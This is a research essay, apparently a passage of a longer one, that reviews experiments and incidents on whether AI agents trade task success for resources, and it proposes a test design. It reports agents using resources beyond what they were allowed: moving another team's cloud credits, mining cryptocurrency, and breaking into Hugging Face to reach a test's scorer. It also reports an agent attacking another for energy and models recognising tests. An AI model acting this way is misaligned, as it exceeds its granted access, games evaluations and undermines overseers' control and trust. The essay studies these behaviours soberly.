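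When an agent can't make progress on its main goal, it can end up pursuing a lower-ranked one instead, and may become quite good at it. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, which is fair if the designers want the second goal, but the behavior is much less welcome if that goal is an accidental preference for resources.

The same thing can happen after training, when a capable agent gets a task that is too hard. Suppose the research agent's best plan has a 0.0004 chance of success, and another plan has no chance but brings in 10,000 processor-hours. With a tolerance of 0.002, the agent takes the processor-hours, because every plan's chance of success is within 0.002 of the best. With a weight of 0.000005 per processor-hour, it also takes them, because they add 0.05 to its total and the best plan's chance of success adds only 0.0004.

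An agent with an exact tie-breaker should keep working on the experiment, but only if it can distinguish a 0.0004 chance of success from zero. If it estimates its chances by simulation, it would need about 2,500 trial runs on average to see one success. Until then, it would estimate a zero chance of success for each plan, so it would take the processor-hours as well.

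## Do language models give up task success for resources, and how could one tell?

There is no good evidence yet that language models give up task success to get resources, mainly because few experiments have given them the chance. Some researchers have measured what models will trade for other things, such as a boss's bonus or relief from imaginary pain. Others have counted how often agents take resources they don't need. A test that can distinguish a tie-breaker from a small weight has to combine these approaches by offering resources that the model can get only by doing worse at its task.

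### Preferences on paper

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They gave each outcome an average value and a spread, and checked how well these numbers predicted each model's choices. The fit was better for larger models. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes.

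This is weak evidence against the near-tie rule, which can produce such circles only when outcomes are close together on the main goal. Three random outcomes from a list of 500 rarely are that close. A single score can also represent an exact tie-breaker's ranking of a finite list, so the good fit is compatible with all three structures.

Mazeika and colleagues also calculated exchange rates between goods by modeling the value of N units of each good as a × ln N + b and comparing the curves. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as highly as ten American ones. The model never made such a trade, and may deny the preference if asked directly. In open-ended questions, even the largest models named their highest-valued option only a little over 60 percent of the time, so these values are an imperfect guide to what a model does.

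The researchers rated how much each outcome would increase an AI's own power and compared the ratings with the models' values. Models of all sizes moderately liked non-coercive power. More capable models tended to dislike coercive power, with some exceptions. But the models may like power for what it makes possible. The same study found that larger models value an intermediate state roughly according to where it leads. The study also gave the models no task, so it did not test whether they would give up task success for power.

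### Paying with points

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, did make models give up points to avoid a stipulated pain. In their game, a model picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, and the prompt told it to get as many as possible. The prompt also said that picking 3 would bring a moment of pain, with an intensity from 1 to 10. The highest score without the pain was 2, so avoiding it meant giving up a point. Without any stipulated pain or pleasure, all nine models picked 3 in all 50 runs.

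Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ picked 3 for the extra point when the pain was slight, but gave up that point when the pain was severe. Each step up the pain scale cut the odds of picking 3 by about 80 percent for GPT-4o and about 94 percent for Claude. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain whatever its intensity. In a second experiment, the prompt promised pleasure for picking 2, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked 3 for the three points however intense the pleasure was.

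Because the price never changed, the three structures predict different patterns:

- An exact tie-breaker always picks 3.
- An agent with a near-tie rule gives up the point at every intensity if its tolerance is at least one point, and never if it is smaller.
- A weighted agent can switch partway along the scale.

So the first three models behaved as if avoiding pain had a weight. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 might have had a tolerance, a large weight, or a rule that put avoiding pain above points. Claude's response to pleasure fits either a tie-breaker or a weight too small to matter even at the top of the scale. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers would have had to vary the number of points at stake too.

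Some answers look more like reactions to particular words than trade-offs between points and pain. When the pain was described in words, Command R+ went back to taking the three points at the worst level, "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play in 78 percent of runs with "extremely intense" pain, but in only 8 percent with "excruciating" pain. The pain also existed only because the prompt declared it, which makes it very different from a resource such as spare processors.

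*Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested whether models would favour a chief executive's bonus over the firm's future income. The models assessed a cut in research spending that would save $75,000 in one quarter, with a stated future loss that varied between trials from $70,000 to $400,000. In 7,134 trials with six models, the tilt towards the bonus stayed positive at every loss tested, though the estimates became less certain. The researchers had left out a seventh model for a reason that depended on its results. Including it reduced the overall effect to 4.2 percentage points.

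A tolerance and a weight both predict that a model stops at some level of loss, and the experiment can't distinguish them because the bonus didn't vary along with the loss. The money also went to the executive, not the model.

*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) addresses the question about resources more directly. Models complete tasks in a fictitious economy to earn credits, which pay for keeping their own instance running. The study counts a kind of task as preferred if a model will give up credits to do it, but a model that needs credits to keep running has an instrumental reason to want them. A second experiment varies both how much disliked work a model takes on and how much this improves another model's workload. Varying both is the right way to find an exchange rate, but every option in this experiment pays the same number of credits, so it can't measure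 what a model would give up for more of them.

### A treasure behind poison

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a grid world where every action uses energy and agents die when they run out. In one experiment, the prompt told the agent to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the way was safe, seven of the eight models complied every time. In another version, the agent had to cross a poison zone, and the prompt warned that stepping into the zone would soon kill the agent. Compliance fell from 100 to 33 percent for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

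Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models put survival above the task, but an agent that dies on the way can't collect the treasure. The three models that always complied advanced only about 6.7 squares on average in the poison version, compared with 12.7 to 14 in the safe one, probably because the poison killed the agents before they reached the treasure. If so, an agent that stayed out of the poison gave up little or no chance of success, and even an agent that cared only about the treasure might have hesitated.

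The samples were also small. All the compliance rates are multiples of one sixth, so each model was probably run six times in each version. For a single model, a difference as large as six out of six against two out of six would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. Since three models changed in the same way, the overall pattern is unlikely to be luck, but the individual percentages are very rough.

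In another experiment, two agents started with 20 units of energy each and no food in reach. GPT-4o attacked the other agent for its energy in 83 percent of trials. When the researchers added one sentence saying that the model was a player in a simulation game, the rate fell to 17 percent. These attacks were self-preservation by the standard of *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities of agents, which counts an action as power-seeking only if it aims at more than an agent needs for short-term survival.

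Agents with plenty of energy would be more informative. When food was abundant and the population had reached its limit, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down and GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Moving uses twice as much energy as staying put but also helps an agent find more, so the exploring doesn't show whether GPT-4o agents preferred a surplus.

### Agents with a shortcut to resources

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven realistic computer tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut. In three of the tasks, the shortcut meant using resources the agent wasn't supposed to use: moving another team's cloud credits, submitting a job through an account with better access to graphics processors, or drawing on a restricted reserve to make an audit pass. Across all seven tasks, agents took the shortcut in 5.1 percent of 1,680 runs.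 Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut.

Two versions of the tasks permitted the shortcut. Agents took it in 17 of 210 runs (about 8 percent) when it was useful for the task and in 1 of 210 when it was useless.

This is the best evidence so far against a general preference for resources. If an agent has R even as an exact tie-breaker, it should accept resources that are permitted and don't harm its task, and these agents almost never did. But only 90 of the 210 runs were about resources. If the single case was among them, the true rate could be as high as about 6 percent. The shortcut also didn't clearly give the agent anything of its own. In the cloud task, for example, the credits went to a team's budget. Taking the shortcut also required extra steps, which an agent may prefer to avoid.

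Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. In one such case, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team to cover a shortfall. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished. Taking the credits helped GLM-5.1 with its task, so it was not giving up success for resources. None of the eight versions required agents to make that trade-off.

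Azarm and Wei also didn't set how much task success an agent would lose by taking extra resources. Each of their Linux tasks had a harmless solution and a power-seeking one that might give the agent some advantage. Across seven models and 2,800 tasks, the automated judge's average score for unnecessary resource acquisition was 0.87 percent before any correction. GPT-5-mini had the highest, at 3.7 percent. The scores didn't take into account whether the agent completed the task, so they can't show whether the extra resources helped or hurt.

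Agents that needed 16 to 20 turns sought power in 8.7 percent of tasks, compared with 1.0 percent for agents that finished within five. A tolerance or a weight could explain this, because a faint preference has more influence when an agent has little chance of success. But longer runs also give an agent more opportunities to do something the judge flags. Another explanation is confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro often started on the next task in the queue without instructions, guessing what to do from the task's name, and the judge sometimes mistook this for power-seeking.

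### Two incidents

The ROME agent's cryptocurrency mining is the observed case that looks most like a preference for resources. *Let It Flow* reports that the security alerts recurred at irregular times across several training runs, and that the mining took computing power away from training and raised costs. But it doesn't compare the scores of episodes with and without mining. If the agent used processors that its own task didn't need, the mining didn't reduce its task success, and would be consistent with a tie-breaker, a tolerance or a weight. The agent could also have been copying mining scripts from its training data, without any preference for money.

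In the second case, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, examined why they took part. METR had AI systems label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning as they joined, and an agent could be labeled with more than one reason.

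| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the test, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 percent of the agents, the main motive was to understand or reach the scorer. So most wanted access in order to get a passing score, and even the 66 that wanted infrastructure or credentials may have wanted them for the same reason. METR didn't have time to check the labels in detail, and an agent's written reasoning may leave out some of its motives. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary that the main model involved was unreleased, and that GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for roughly 5 percent of the activity. Other models may have different motives.

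Some agents gave up their own chances of success, though not for resources. They volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their task but would give the other agents information about the scorer. Many already thought they would fail, because their task was impossible or they expected the scorer to disqualify them. An agent that puts its chance of success at zero loses nothing by volunteering, so even a preference that only breaks ties could lead it to help. One agent with a large budget left hesitated, then reasoned that its own chance might be near zero anyway. Nobody can work out an exchange rate without knowing what chance of success each agent thought it was giving up.

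### A test with several sizes and prices

Suppose a coding agent can finish its job in two ways. One passes every graded check, while the other fails some checks but leaves the agent in control of spare processor-hours that don't help with the job. The researchers vary the number of hours and the share of checks the agent must fail to get them, and test every combination.

The switching conditions predict a different pattern for each structure. The table gives the largest loss each agent accepts out of 0, 1, 5 and 20 percent of the checks. The near-tie agent has a tolerance of 2 percent, and the weighted agent will give up 0.03 percent of the checks per processor-hour.

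| Processor-hours offered | Exact tie-breaking | Near-tie rule | Weighted trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 1% | 20% |

Only the weighted agent's limit grows with the offer, with exact values of 0.3, 3 and 30 percent. The last two agents would look identical in an experiment that offered only 100 hours, and the weighted agent would look like an exact tie-breaker in one that offered only 10.

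Tests cannot prove that an agent's preference for resources is only a tie-breaker. If an agent refuses to give up 1 percent of task success for 1,000 hours, its weight on resources must be below 0.001 percent per hour, but it could still be above zero. Refusing larger offers, or offers that require a smaller sacrifice, lowers this limit but never brings it to zero. The tests should also include offers that require no sacrifice, because only those distinguish an exact tie-breaker from an agent with no preference for resources.

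The offers should also cover a wide range of sizes in case the preference levels off. If the value of the hours stops growing at around 1,000, a weighted agent gives up about as much task success for 10,000 hours as for 100,000, just as a near-tie agent would. Only the smaller offers would then reveal the weight.

Splitting an offer can show whether a tolerance applies to each step or to the whole job. The researchers could offer 1,000 hours for 5 percent of the checks and, in a separate run, make ten offers of 100 hours for 0.5 percent each. The weighted agent accepts every offer. A near-tie agent with a 2 percent tolerance refuses the single large offer. If its tolerance resets at every step, it accepts all ten small offers and loses 5 percent in total. If the tolerance covers the whole job, it stops after four, having lost 2 percent.

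#### How many trials?

A faint preference may show up in only a few percent of choices. Suppose an agent accepts an offer 5 percent of the time and makes the same choice by mistake 1 percent of the time when there are no resources to gain. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of trials needed in each condition is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.05 − 0.01)² ≈ 280

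The first bracket depends on the significance level and the power, the second is the random variation in the two rates, and the denominator is the squared difference between the rates.

Three sizes and four levels of lost task success make 12 conditions. With a matching control for each, the test needs about 6,700 trials per model, nearly as many as *Loyalty Capture* ran across six models combined. Fitting one curve to all the results would require fewer trials. With the 50 runs per condition that Keeling and colleagues used, an acceptance rate would have to reach roughly 16 percent to be reliably distinguishable from 1 percent. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had only 21 runs per model in each version, so their data provide little evidence about faint preferences in any one model.

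These numbers are for independent trials. Hundreds of runs with the same prompt may show only how a model reacts to that prompt, so the wording and the tasks should also vary.

### What could distort the results?

An agent may accept the hours because it expects to need them. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents Under Resource Constraints* (Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows that rational agents choose differently when running out of resources would end their run. They don't need to value resources for their own sake to do this. The test should therefore make clear to the agent that the job ends when the agent submits it and that running out of hours has no consequences.

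The agent may not believe this, so researchers could also vary how useful the hours are, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did with their shortcuts, and see whether the agent still gives up task success for them as their usefulness falls to zero. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of users affect language models, uses versions of the same task that differ only in who benefits. A resource test could likewise assign the hours to the agent, to an unrelated team or to nobody. If the agent gives up the same amount of task success in all three cases, it doesn't want the hours for itself.

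A model that picks at random accepts half of all offers in a two-way choice, so an acceptance rate near half may not reflect a preference. A similar problem arises in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), where Claude models could enter four rooms with different content. In one condition, the room with their favourite content cost ten times as much as the one with content they disliked. The paper argues that a share of around 25 percent for the expensive room shouldn't count as chance, because the tenfold price should have reduced visits. That could be right, but a model that ignored both content and price would produce the same 25 percent. Testing several prices would help, because the share would fall as the price rose if the model took price into account.

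Researchers should sometimes include a decoy, a second option that fails the same number of checks but offers nothing in return, and compare how often the agent picks it with how often it picks the option that offers resources. They should also present the options in both orders, since some models favour whichever comes first. *Social Priors* does this and makes the model carry out the task it picks, so that the choice has consequences. Because a model that chooses by the softmax rule has no sharp cut-off, researchers should estimate the number of failed checks at which it accepts the resources half the time. This number grows in proportion to the hours offered for a weighted agent, but stays about the same for a near-tie agent.

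A model that realises it is in a safety test may refuse every offer and so appear to have no preference for resources. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched their records and found 11 runs out of 1,680 in which a model clearly recognised a test. In ten of these it didn't take the shortcut. Models may recognise tests without mentioning it, so the true number could be higher. An agent that gets twelve strange offers of processor-hours in a row will probably become suspicious. Experimenters should spread the offers over ordinary jobs, one to a job, and let a deadline or a shared queue determine what the agent gives up by accepting.

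If the rules forbid taking the hours, a refusal may show only that the model follows rules. If the prompt draws too much attention to the hours, the model may take them because the prompt reads like a request to do so. The fairest test permits taking the hours in a policy document and doesn't mention them in the instructions.

### How have Turner's predictions held up?

Alongside his argument for intrinsic power-seeking, Turner made two predictions about AI systems built within three years, that is, by late 2027. He called the predictions imprecise and held them with varying confidence.

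The first prediction, that agents are easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, is untested on the present evidence. Azarm and Wei always found power-seeking when they asked for it, but language models follow most explicit instructions, and the study had no other goal for comparison. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that permitting shortcuts raised their number from 4 to 17 in 210 runs, but they had no comparison either. A proper test would use the same amount of training or prompting to encourage one copy of a model to take extra processors and another to do something harmless, such as adding extra comments to code, and then measure which habit grew more.

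The second prediction is that agents will seek power in situations unlike their training, but not as part of any larger plan to gain power. The evidence is mixed. ROME's mining came in irregular bursts, and *Let It Flow* describes no larger plan behind it, which fits. But the mining happened during training, and the prediction is about what agents do outside it. The agents in the computer tasks didn't seem to be planning against their users either. However, the researchers judged that the agent was trying to complete its task in 83 of the 86 runs with shortcuts, which looks like ordinary instrumental behaviour.

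The Hugging Face agents coordinated for days, so they had a larger plan, but its aim was a passing score, not power. METR found that agents often joined the break-in without a clear idea of how it would help them, hoping to find something useful. This resembles what Turner described and could be a habit of gathering access for its own sake, but it could also be the caution that Gwern expected of any flexible agent.

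The second prediction is therefore partly right as a description, since agents do sometimes take resources without an obvious plan, but this doesn't yet support the explanation behind it. To support that, researchers would have to find agents that keep taking resources after they stop being useful. When the shortcuts in the computer tasks were permitted but useless, agents took them at most once in 210 runs.
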